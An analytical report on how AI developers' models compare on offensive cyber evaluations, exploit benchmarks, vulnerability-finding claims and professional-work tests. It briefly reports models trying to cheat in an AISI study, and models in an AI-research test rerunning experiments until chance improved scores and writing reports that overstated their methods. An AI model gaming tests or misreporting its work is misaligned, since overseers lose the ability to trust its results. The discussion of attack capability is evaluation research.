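Several results suggest that the leading developers are advancing together. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both appeared in April, and AISI ranked their gains in cyber ability among the largest it had seen since it began testing. A breakthrough known only to Anthropic would not explain OpenAI's gain in the same month. In May, AISI did not know whether the two models were an isolated break from the earlier trend or the start of a faster one.

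We would also expect the leader to change if no developer had a lasting advantage. If two developers improve at the same pace and each releases a model every four months, two months after the other, each will hold first place for two months at a time. The developer whose model an evaluator has tested most recently will usually appear to be ahead.

A developer's lead means more if it lasts beyond a rival's next release. By that standard, Anthropic had a real lead in exploit writing in the spring, because GPT-5.5 was released after Mythos Preview and still scored well below it on ExploitBench. Anthropic had no comparable lead on The Last Ones. OpenAI's December lead cannot yet be judged this way, because AISI has not published a Zero Energy result for any other developer's model.

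The argument that test scores can hide one model's lead over another is based on tests where some models already score close to the maximum. Irregular's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol includes a set of short tasks called Atomic Challenges.

| Type of short task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
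| Evasion of detection | 51% | 52% |

The models had similar network scores, but on Zero Energy one failed every time and the other succeeded in every completed run. Similar scores on short tasks could also hide an equally large difference between Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

Astra's advantage seems smaller when a model has to avoid detection. On tasks that tested evasion, Astra was hardly better than Sol, and Zero Energy did not require a model to hide from human defenders. On a range with an active security team, Astra's lead over Sol might therefore be much smaller, or a rival that is better at staying hidden might do best.

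ExploitBench has the same problem with high scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the original version but 39.0% on one rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog. Leaked answers or harder flaws may explain the drop, but in either case the rebuilt version leaves room for a stronger model to score higher.

Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym is more impressive than it looks. According to Epoch AI, the test's developers estimated that an attacker could use only 60 to 70% of its flaws to run code. If Astra's score is a share of all 898 flaws, it succeeded on roughly 61 to 71% of those where success was possible. A better model could still score higher.

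Models released only a few months apart can have very different pass rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, always failed on Zero Energy, while GPT-6.2 Astra, released about four months later in November, always succeeded. Some of the difference may be unrelated to the release dates, because Sol belongs to a cheaper line of models. AISI added that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

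A model from Anthropic or Google that failed every run on Zero Energy could therefore be only a few months behind. If a model released at about the same time as GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in most runs, that would be strong evidence that more than one developer's models have the ability. A failure would be weaker evidence against this, particularly if the model came from a developer's cheaper line or had a small token budget.

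The evidence favours the view that developers are advancing together and that leads are temporary, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. Where evaluators gave both companies' models the same task and published each model's score by name, the company that was behind was never far behind for long. Two results do fit the view that one developer's model stands alone: Mythos Preview was ahead in exploit writing for some months, and no published result shows a rival matching the Astra models on Zero Energy.

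### Developers with few or no public results

That judgement is based on models from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. They made all nine models that AISI listed in its April results for The Last Ones, and the closed models it named in its July comparison with open ones. They also made all the models in AISI's cheating study, so The Decoder's headline, *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, covers only their models.

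Google and Meta have some public results on difficult cyber tests, but the results are of limited use. Google reported 0% on CyScenarioBench for Gemini 3 Pro, and Meta reported 0% for Muse Spark. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that different companies' scores on this test are comparable, so both models scored lower than Mythos Preview.

Gemini 3 Pro dates from late 2025, when every other developer's models also scored zero, so its score does not show that Google was behind its competitors at the time. Epoch AI published both scores in June, so neither covers a model from the second half of the year. A score of zero also does not show any partial progress.

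*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details. We can infer little about expert-level skill from this, but it shows that someone may have tested a company's models even if they have no public score.

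xAI and Microsoft have even less on record. Both have testing agreements with CAISI, but neither has a named result on The Last Ones or Zero Energy. One of the four unnamed models that completed The Last Ones could have come from xAI or Google. The published count is compatible with that, and equally compatible with all four coming from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Evaluators have limited time and tend to concentrate on the strongest models. AISI, for example, fits its time-horizon trend to the most capable models at each date. A developer's absence from published results is therefore slight evidence that its models were not among the strongest. The developer may instead have declined to provide a model, the evaluator may not have reached it yet, or the results may be confidential.

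AISI has published no Zero Energy results for any Anthropic model, though it has published results for Claude Mythos 5 on three newer ranges. Mythos 5 dates from June, five months before GPT-6.2 Astra, so even a Zero Energy score for it would not show which company was ahead in December.

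## What the tests show for open-weight models

In late 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models at hacking already depended on the task. CAISI compared several models on Cybench, a set of security puzzles, and on CVE-Bench, where a model has to exploit known flaws in web applications.

| Model | Weights | Cybench | CVE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Closed | 73.5% | 65.6% |
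| Opus 4 (Anthropic) | Closed | 46.9% | 66.7% |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Open | 49.5% | 42.2% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Open | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (DeepSeek) | Open | 40.0% | 36.7% |

OpenAI's open model scored slightly higher than Opus 4 on the puzzles but 24.5 points lower on the web applications. GPT-5 was well ahead of all three open models on both tests. In 2026 the British and American institutes tested four newer open models, all Chinese, and gave them much longer tasks as well.

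### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026. It chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because each was a candidate for the best open model at hacking when it came out. On the 70 puzzles, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of February. It also did about as well as they did in each of the four difficulty tiers, although eight expert-level puzzles are too few to rule out a difference in that tier. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

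Both open models did worse against closed models on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, than they had on the puzzles. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on the puzzles but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the network attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell below Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI saw broadly the same results on its other ranges.

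On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of the attack with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6, the closed model it had matched on puzzles, until it stalled at step 11, about a third of the way through the attack. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April results.

### What the runs cost

The open models were cheaper to run. AISI estimated the costs from the developers' advertised prices.

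| Comparison | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: about $46 |
| Range run of 100 million tokens | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| Each puzzle that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Each puzzle that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4 Pro: $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost a little over half as much as Opus 4.6 for the same number of tokens, but only 40% as much per solved puzzle, so it probably also used fewer tokens on those puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost advantage over Opus 4.5 was smaller per puzzle than per token, so it probably used more tokens, but it was so cheap that this hardly mattered.

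The puzzle costs cover only puzzles that both models in a pair solved every time. An open model's cost per success would be higher on harder puzzles, because failed attempts also cost money. AISI also ran the open models through other companies' services, whose prices may differ from the developers' own.

Whether DeepSeek V4 Pro's lower price makes up for its weaker performance depends on why it fails. An attacker could buy 71 DeepSeek runs on the network for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. If each run had a 2% chance of completing the attack, 71 independent runs would have a 76% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^71). But if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires, its chance is close to zero and the extra runs add almost nothing.

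### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment a week later and updated it in August.

Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for flaws in a browser engine, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. ExploitBench checks 16 capabilities for each flaw, so these scores mean that Kimi K3 demonstrated about five per flaw and the American models about twelve. Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the American models achieved it on an average of 20.

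Kimi K3 also trailed models that were no longer the best, such as GPT-5.5, which was released in April and scored 40.7% when CAISI tested it earlier in July. Kimi K3 was therefore more than three months behind at writing exploits, but the institutes did not publish a score for an older closed model that it matched.

On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. If that attempt counts as 32 steps, the other nine averaged only about 15, so Kimi K3 usually got about as far as Opus 4.6, a model from February that never completed the attack.

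Kimi K3's single completion is weak evidence that it was better than Opus 4.6, whose ten failures could have been bad luck. But it shows that an open-weight model could carry out the whole attack. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. AISI had reached the same conclusion about Mythos Preview three months earlier, although Mythos Preview succeeded more often.

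### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In December 2026 AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges. By then anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but access to Mythos 5 was tightly restricted. In June the US government had ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

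One of the ranges described in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) is Doing Life, which simulates a small company network that follows basic security guidance. Every machine runs antivirus software, administrators have switched off the weaker login methods, and the computers sign the traffic between them. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps.

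In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network with no login details, and its only way in is a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately left exposed. The machines have their security updates, and user accounts have fewer privileges. The third range was Zero Energy, the hardened network that OpenAI's two Astra models had already broken into.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
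|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 completed; average step 20 | 2 of 10 completed; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 completed | None of 10 completed; best attempt reached step 21 |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 completed | None of 12 completed |

Both models used the same scaffold and Kali Linux tools, with no internet access and up to 200 million tokens per attempt, twice the budget for The Last Ones.

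There are too few results to show that the models were equally good. On Doing Life, three completions in ten are compatible with a true success rate from 11 to 60%, and two in ten with a rate from 6 to 51%. The average step reached is better evidence of similar ability. Even the failed attempts got most of the way, reaching about step 19 on average for Kimi K3.1 Pro and step 18 for Mythos 5.

The Zero Energy results were the first that AISI published for models from companies other than OpenAI. Twelve failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 24%, which is still far below the Astra models' 100% success rate in completed runs. Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model, so its failure is weak evidence of what the company's best model could do in December. Kimi K3.1 Pro's failure is better evidence about open-weight models, because Moonshot had published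 its weights only in November.

AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards switched off but used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it. The Kimi model refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to jailbreak it. An ordinary user could therefore expect the same help from it, while most users of Anthropic's models could not get the help AISI got from Mythos 5.

Older open models had similarly attempted offensive cyber tasks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests in one of CAISI's tests but never refused to develop an exploit when the task was not presented as malicious. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks.

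Each successful Kimi K3.1 Pro run cost about $42, but that figure excludes failed runs. If a failed run cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. A failed run could cost more if it used up its whole token budget. Martin notes that AISI did not publish a comparable cost for Mythos 5.

Neither Doing Life range had human or automated defenders, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI had also planted an attack path in each. Kimi K3.1 Pro could get past antivirus software and basic precautions, but its failure on Zero Energy suggests that it could not reliably break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses. This limit may be temporary, as the NCSC expects open models to match today's best closed models during 2027.

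### Where open models are furthest behind

In AISI's July comparison, open models came closest to closed ones on short, separate tasks and were further behind on a long attack. Kimi K3 failed to run code on any of the 41 browser flaws, which suggests that writing exploits was another weakness. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 only partly support this. GLM-5.2 trailed three closed models on the short puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond and on ExploitBench.

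| Closed model | GLM-5.2's deficit on puzzles | GLM-5.2's deficit on ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 26 points | 36 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 31 points | 19 points |

GLM-5.2 was further behind Anthropic's two models in writing exploits, but further behind OpenAI's model on the puzzles. Percentage points on the two tests are not equivalent, since ExploitBench gives partial credit. Even so, the reversal suggests that open models look weak at exploits partly because Anthropic's models, which set the standard in the spring, are strong at them.

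The December results also weaken the case that open models are furthest behind on long network attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed like a closed model four to five months older, which is about the lag AISI measured on short puzzles in July. The ranges were different and there were few attempts, so this does not prove that the extra lag on long attacks has gone.

There is no such sign that open-weight models are catching up at writing exploits, which AISI did not test in December. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. An open model could therefore catch up at attacking networks with basic defences while remaining well behind at attacking a modern browser.

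Open models that matched a six-month-old model were still much less capable than the best closed models. In December, the best closed model completed Zero Energy every time, while the best open model never did.

### Why an open model stalls

AISI could not tell from the step counts alone whether the open models stalled because they lacked a security skill or because they could not keep a long plan going.

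GLM-5.2's results seem to favour the second explanation. It matched Opus 4.6 on puzzles at every difficulty level, including the expert tier, but fell behind on the network. If the two models had the same skills, GLM-5.2 must have been worse at using them over a long run. However, the puzzles may not have tested the skill that GLM-5.2 needed at step 12, and the expert tier is too small to cover every technique in the attack.

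The attack begins with exploring the network and exploiting a website, then goes on to stolen login details and movement between machines. Reverse engineering and an attack on the systems that build and distribute the company's software come later. TechInformed notes that the later steps need both longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that was weak in either respect would therefore tend to stop in the same part of the network, which makes it harder to tell which weakness stopped it.

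Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, which it could not have done if it entirely lacked a necessary skill, unless it found a shortcut. Most of its failures on that test therefore probably came from unreliability, either in carrying out a difficult step or in keeping track of the attack. Its ExploitBench results look more like a lack of skill, because it failed to reach full code execution on 41 different flaws. But ExploitBench also requires sustained work, so poor persistence could have contributed.

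An evaluator could separate the two explanations by starting a model just before the step where it usually stalls, with a fresh memory and everything an attacker would have collected by then. The model's problem would be persistence if it got past the step, and probably a lack of skill if it kept failing. The logs could also help, since a missing skill should stop most attempts at the same step, while poor persistence should end them at many different steps.

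An attacker can make up for a model's poor persistence more easily than for its lack of skill, at least if the attacker lacks that skill too. To compensate for poor persistence, the attacker could use a better scaffold that keeps notes for the model, restart the model when it goes in circles, or, if the model is cheap, let it make many more attempts.

### AISLE's claim about small models

These tests measure how well models exploit flaws and attack simulated networks, but not how well open models find unknown flaws in large, real programs. Mythos Preview became famous partly for finding such flaws. In April 2026, the start-up AISLE argued that much smaller open models could find some of the same ones.

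Fort described the tests behind this claim in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. Fort founded AISLE, which sells a system for finding and fixing software flaws and uses models from several developers. Fort's main conclusion, that the system around a model matters more than the model, is also an argument for buying AISLE's product. But Fort published the full prompts and answers, so others could check them.

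One test used a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as a major find. Fort gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, the function containing the flaw, told them what the function did and which value came from the network, and asked them to look for security problems. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, a version of gpt-oss, uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

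The models' results differed much more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only a larger version of gpt-oss worked out the whole chain of reasoning, and Kimi K2 worked out part of it. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, rated the OpenBSD code as secure. Fort concluded that no model was best at every security task.

Critics replied that AISLE had done the hardest part for the models. In a discussion titled *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the models' task to looking for a needle among two pieces of straw instead of in a haystack. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the claims of Mythos sceptics, also objected that AISLE had told the models where to look and what to look for. The essay added that well-known commentators, including the security expert Bruce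 Schneier, had quoted AISLE's article.

The objection describes the tests correctly. Fort acknowledges that the models received the vulnerable function directly, often with hints, and that their results were an upper limit on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous search. Fort answers that a good system narrows the search before the model examines the code, as Anthropic's own system does. That is reasonable, but these tests did not measure how well a system could narrow the search.

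False alarms are a more serious problem. AISLE gave six of the models the corrected FreeBSD function three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only the larger gpt-oss was right every time on both the flawed and corrected versions. A model that reports a flaw in almost any code will find nearly every real one, but its reports will be of little use because so many will be false.

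Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, ten of them with a serious flaw, and a model wrongly flags two thirds of the sound ones. The model would raise more than 66,000 false alarms and find at most ten real flaws. Its false alarm rate on ordinary code is probably much lower, since the corrected function differs only slightly from a flawed one. But even a 1% rate would mean about 100 false alarms for each real flaw.

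### Attempts to test the claim on whole programs

AISLE's later *System Over Model* introduced nano-analyzer, a free tool that has small models examine a whole codebase instead of selected snippets. AISLE reported that the tool detected the FreeBSD flaw in repeated tests, with models as small as the 3.6-billion-parameter one, and that FreeBSD's maintainers had confirmed new bugs it found. This answers part of the objection, because nobody had to point the model to the right function. But these results are AISLE's own account, and the company knew which flaw it hoped to find when it tested the tool.

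An independent rerun, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, gave a less clear result. It ran nano-analyzer with two open-weight models on about 50 files, which made up the whole of the relevant part of FreeBSD. Both models seemed at first to have missed the flaw, but another run cast doubt on that conclusion. Small models may therefore be able to find it, but a user cannot rely on a single run. The test also covered much less code than a whole operating system, and that code was already known to contain a serious flaw.

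The blog post *Will It Mythos?* (2026) describes a test that separates recognising a flaw from finding it. Its author collected nine flaws that Mythos had found and restored the code to its state before each repair. Several models could identify every flaw when told where and what to look for. The benchmark measures whether a model can find and describe the flaws without that help. The author included only flaws that Claude Opus could identify when pointed to them, so this sample cannot show what share of Mythos' finds other models would recognise.

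Epoch AI offers a way to reconcile AISLE's results with the praise for Mythos Preview. It thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview probably stood out by raising fewer false alarms and better judging how serious each flaw was. Skill at writing exploits helps with this, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. The small models in AISLE's follow-up test were weakest in the same area.

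AISLE's tests also suggest a limit to how well small models can exploit the flaws they find. When AISLE asked the models how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw with too little space for the full attack code, none proposed Mythos Preview's solution of delivering the code in 15 pieces. Some suggested other approaches, which AISLE did not test. Fort accepted that Mythos Preview's real lead might be in this kind of engineering, but argued that defenders need it less often than they need to find and repair flaws.

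AISLE has since pointed to results on real software. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counted three publicly listed FreeBSD flaws each for Anthropic and AISLE in the same release cycle. In August 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl's code and that OpenAI's security tool listed no flaws. Fort (2026) reports in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* that AISLE then found six flaws that were added to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

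The curl result is harder to dismiss than the April tests, because AISLE had no known answer to aim for and Stenberg had already publicly recorded the other tools' lack of findings. It is good evidence that a well-designed system can find flaws that a stronger model misses. But AISLE's system does not run only on open-weight models, and Fort has said that the company's earlier work used Anthropic's models, among others. To show that open-weight models are good enough for this work, AISLE would have to run the same system on curl with only open models and report how many of the six flaws it still found and how many false alarms it raised.

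## Whether the pattern holds outside cyber security, and what explains it

In the cyber tests, Anthropic and OpenAI took turns in the lead. Tests of other expert work cover Google's models much better, and the lead changes hands there too.

### Professional work

OpenAI's GDPval compares a model's work with a professional's. Most newer tests of this kind instead mark the model's work against a long list of criteria. In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) introduced a Google DeepMind test of 200 tasks from 83 occupations that depend on reading drawings, scans, maps and charts. Professionals with at least five years' experience wrote the tasks, which have about 71 criteria each. The test has two scores, and the stricter one counts only criteria that the previous generation of models had not mastered.

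Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came first on that score with 56.6%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came second with 54.3%, a difference within statistical noise. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four models. Google built the test, but its model did not come first. Another OpenAI model did the marking, so favouritism is unlikely to explain Astra's low place. That model agreed with human experts on 96.2% of criteria.

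*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested 20 model configurations from 12 developers on questions about large spreadsheets. An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion, so an answer that lists only seven of the eight correct codes fails. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 38.3% of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 30.3%. No OpenAI model in the test exceeded 25%.

Two other comparisons cover slightly older models. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used 615 questions from business-school cases and gave partial credit. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) collected results from the summer, including those from Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks.

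| Test | Leading model | Best model from another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Business cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic), 88.4% | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI), 87.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), 52.7% | 12.2 points lower |
| GDP.xlsx | Gemini 4 Argon (Google), 38.3% | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), 30.3% |
| MKA | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), 56.6% | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), 54.3% |

The leads on the four tests are split among three companies, and two of the leads are too small to mean much. The lead on GDP.xlsx is also uncertain. The test has only 70 tasks, so each score has a standard error of up to about 5.5 to 6 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is up to about 8 points, which is as large as the lead.

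The ranking could also partly reflect how Surge AI, the company behind GDP.xlsx, chose its tasks. Each task author started from work that frontier models had already failed at. If the authors had mostly used one developer's models, the test would cover more of those models' weaknesses than of other models'.

These tests also measure different things, although they all involve professional work. When Singh and colleagues removed Gemini 4 Carbon's image-viewing tool, the model's GDPval score did not change, but its stricter MKA score fell by about 5.9 points. A developer could therefore be well behind at reading technical drawings without its GDPval score showing it.

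### Science and AI research

AISI's specialist baselines in biology and chemistry are less useful for comparing developers. Its Frontier AI Trends Report gives a best result of up to 60% above the specialists' average, but that result doesn't show how many companies' models had outperformed the specialists.

GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, covers more companies. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compiles published scores for 34 models from ten developers, up to March 2026. The five best models at repairing software were within 1.3 percentage points of one another on that skill, but their GPQA scores spanned 9.1 points. Models with similar coding scores can therefore differ noticeably on written science questions, though GPQA does not test whether a model can plan or troubleshoot a laboratory experiment.

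The leading models are still weak at original AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the paper on that method. It gave each model 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

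Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after correcting for how much it slowed training, and 35% without that correction. Sol seems to have got this gain by copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

This is weak evidence that OpenAI was ahead in AI research, because the test used a single research problem and neither model came close to solving it. The two models also failed in similar ways. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both wrote reports that overstated how new and useful their methods were.

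GPT-6 Astra later got the highest score, but it had probably memorised the human method and rebuilt part of it. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild the method and gave up after several bad results. Both companies' models therefore had trouble both finding a new idea and carrying out a known one.

Not every large developer is close to the leaders. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Meta's Muse Wonder, released the month before, scored 44. That score does not cover Meta's stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored higher than Muse Wonder in June, with 51, although Artificial Analysis may have changed the index since then. The close results elsewhere are mostly between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

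### The general factor in benchmark scores

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 would mean that both rank the models identically. The correlation is almost as high between benchmarks from different fields (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same field (0.79).

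Researchers summarise this agreement by extracting a general factor. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did so for 96 model configurations, each a model at one effort setting, on twelve benchmarks that included GDPval. The data form a table with a row for each configuration and a column for each benchmark. Zhu first rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 12. A computer then finds the weighted sum that varies most from one model to another:

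general score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled score on the first benchmark, w₁ is that benchmark's weight, and the squares of the weights sum to 1. The variance of this sum would be only a little above 1 if the benchmarks had nothing in common, and 12 if they all measured exactly the same thing. Zhu's result was 9.53, or 79.4% of the total variance.

The analysis then computes a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first. In Zhu's data, this second sum had a variance of 0.91. Random numbers in a table of the same size can easily produce a second sum with that much variance, so the standard rule counts only one factor.

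This procedure is called principal component analysis. Factor analysis is similar but sets aside the part of each benchmark's variation that no other benchmark shares. Zhu also used factor analysis, extracting three factors to see how dominant the first was. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation.

Other studies also find a dominant factor, but they differ on its size. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) attributes 75% of the variation among 156 models to one factor. Its scores came from Artificial Analysis, as Zhu's did, so its similar result does not independently confirm Zhu's. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that the first component explains only about half of the variance in Epoch AI's own collection, which also includes tests of video and computer use.

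Part of the factor is progress over time. A model from 2019 will score lower than one from 2025 on almost any test, so a study that includes both will find that scores on all the tests are correlated. In Zhu's data, release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor. Removing the effect of date cut that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the uncertainty range included no drop at all.

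Professional work does not seem to be a separate ability. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation on the four benchmarks closest to paid work, and three factors explained 81%. A company whose model is good at reasoning and coding can therefore expect it to be good at office work too.

A general factor does not mean that rival developers' models are equally capable, however, because it would be just as strong if one company led on everything. It is more relevant to the claim that a model is exceptional at only one kind of work, because it makes such models look uncommon.

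### Developers' profiles

The variation that the general factor doesn't explain partly corresponds to which company made the model. Epoch AI's second component combined good scores at operating computers and completing long tasks with poor scores at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that best fit this pattern were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". The component was only borderline statistically significant.

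Amin found a similar difference with a simpler method, a straight line that predicts a model's science score from its coding score:

predicted science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on coding, so the line predicts 87.9 on science. It actually scored 91.3, about 3.4 points higher. Google's models averaged 5.5 points above the line. Anthropic's averaged 6.9 points below it, so they were better at coding than you would expect from their science scores.

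Most of these scores came from the developers themselves, and test settings can change a score a lot. Giving the same GPT-5.4 model more computing time moved it 7.8 points towards science. That shift is larger than either company's average distance from the line, so some of the apparent difference between developers could come from how they ran the tests.

Developers' strengths and weaknesses also change. The older Claude models in Epoch AI's analysis were weak at vision, but Fable 5.2 came first on MKA, whose tasks depend on vision. Anthropic may have worked on the weakness, or general progress may have removed it.

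By the summer of 2026, different models led at different kinds of work, but the leading ones were close on average. According to *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores across 14 benchmarks averaged 97.6% of the best score, and on each one, the best score belonged to Sol or Claude Fable 5. An exception to this closeness was ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, where Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 30.2% and the previous record was Sol's 7.8%.

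### How an average hides one model's strength

Suppose an index weights twelve benchmarks equally, and one model beats its closest rival by 24 points on one of them but ties on the rest. That model will be only two points ahead on the index. If the rival is instead three points better on each of the other eleven, the specialised model will be behind, even though it may be the only one that can do a particular dangerous task.

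More elaborate indexes have the same problem. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks using a statistical model that accounts for their difficulty, but warns that a highly specialised AI model may score low despite being very capable in its own field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which presents a method of this kind, acknowledges that it describes each model with a single number, although two models may rank differently in different fields.

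Extracting more factors does not solve the problem, because the method finds patterns that many models share. If one of Zhu's 96 configurations did three standard deviations better on a single benchmark than its general ability predicts, it would add only about 0.09 (3² / 96) to a total variance of 12, so the analysis would treat even a real breakthrough by one developer as noise.

Calculations from benchmark scores also cannot reveal a skill that the benchmarks leave out. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover academic knowledge, coding, long documents, following instructions and simulated office work, but not hacking. *AI Cartography* (2026) adds that two models can have the same total score on every benchmark but different underlying abilities, because they may have solved different questions.

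The general factor is therefore a reason to expect that an unusually good hacking model will be good at most other things. A model could still have an unusual strength in hacking, and only a direct comparison on hacking tasks can show whether one does.

### Hacking skill as a by-product

Hacking requires a model to read code, reason about how a system behaves and keep working for hours. If improving these general skills also improves hacking, companies whose models have similar general ability should get similar results on cyber tests, even without aiming to. This would explain why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large gains in the same month.

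Moonshot AI has published a rare experiment on this question. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model to carry out tasks. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Maier reports that the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws rose steadily as this training increased. Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice tasks.

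Before releasing the weights, Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It compared versions trained with and without the material on an internal test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to run code of its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version 81.0%, and the original Kimi K3 33.3%.

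The released model therefore kept 47.7 of the 57.2 points that the fuller training had added, or 83%. On the log-odds scale that CAISI's ratings use, it kept about 73% of the gain. On either measure, most of the improvement did not depend on the material that Moonshot removed.

This is good evidence for the by-product explanation, but the figures come from Moonshot's own test. Both versions also started from Kimi K3, whose original training probably included a lot about security, and some security material may have escaped the filter. The experiment suggests that better general training helps a model use what it learned about hacking in earlier training, but it does not show that a model could learn to hack from ordinary code alone.

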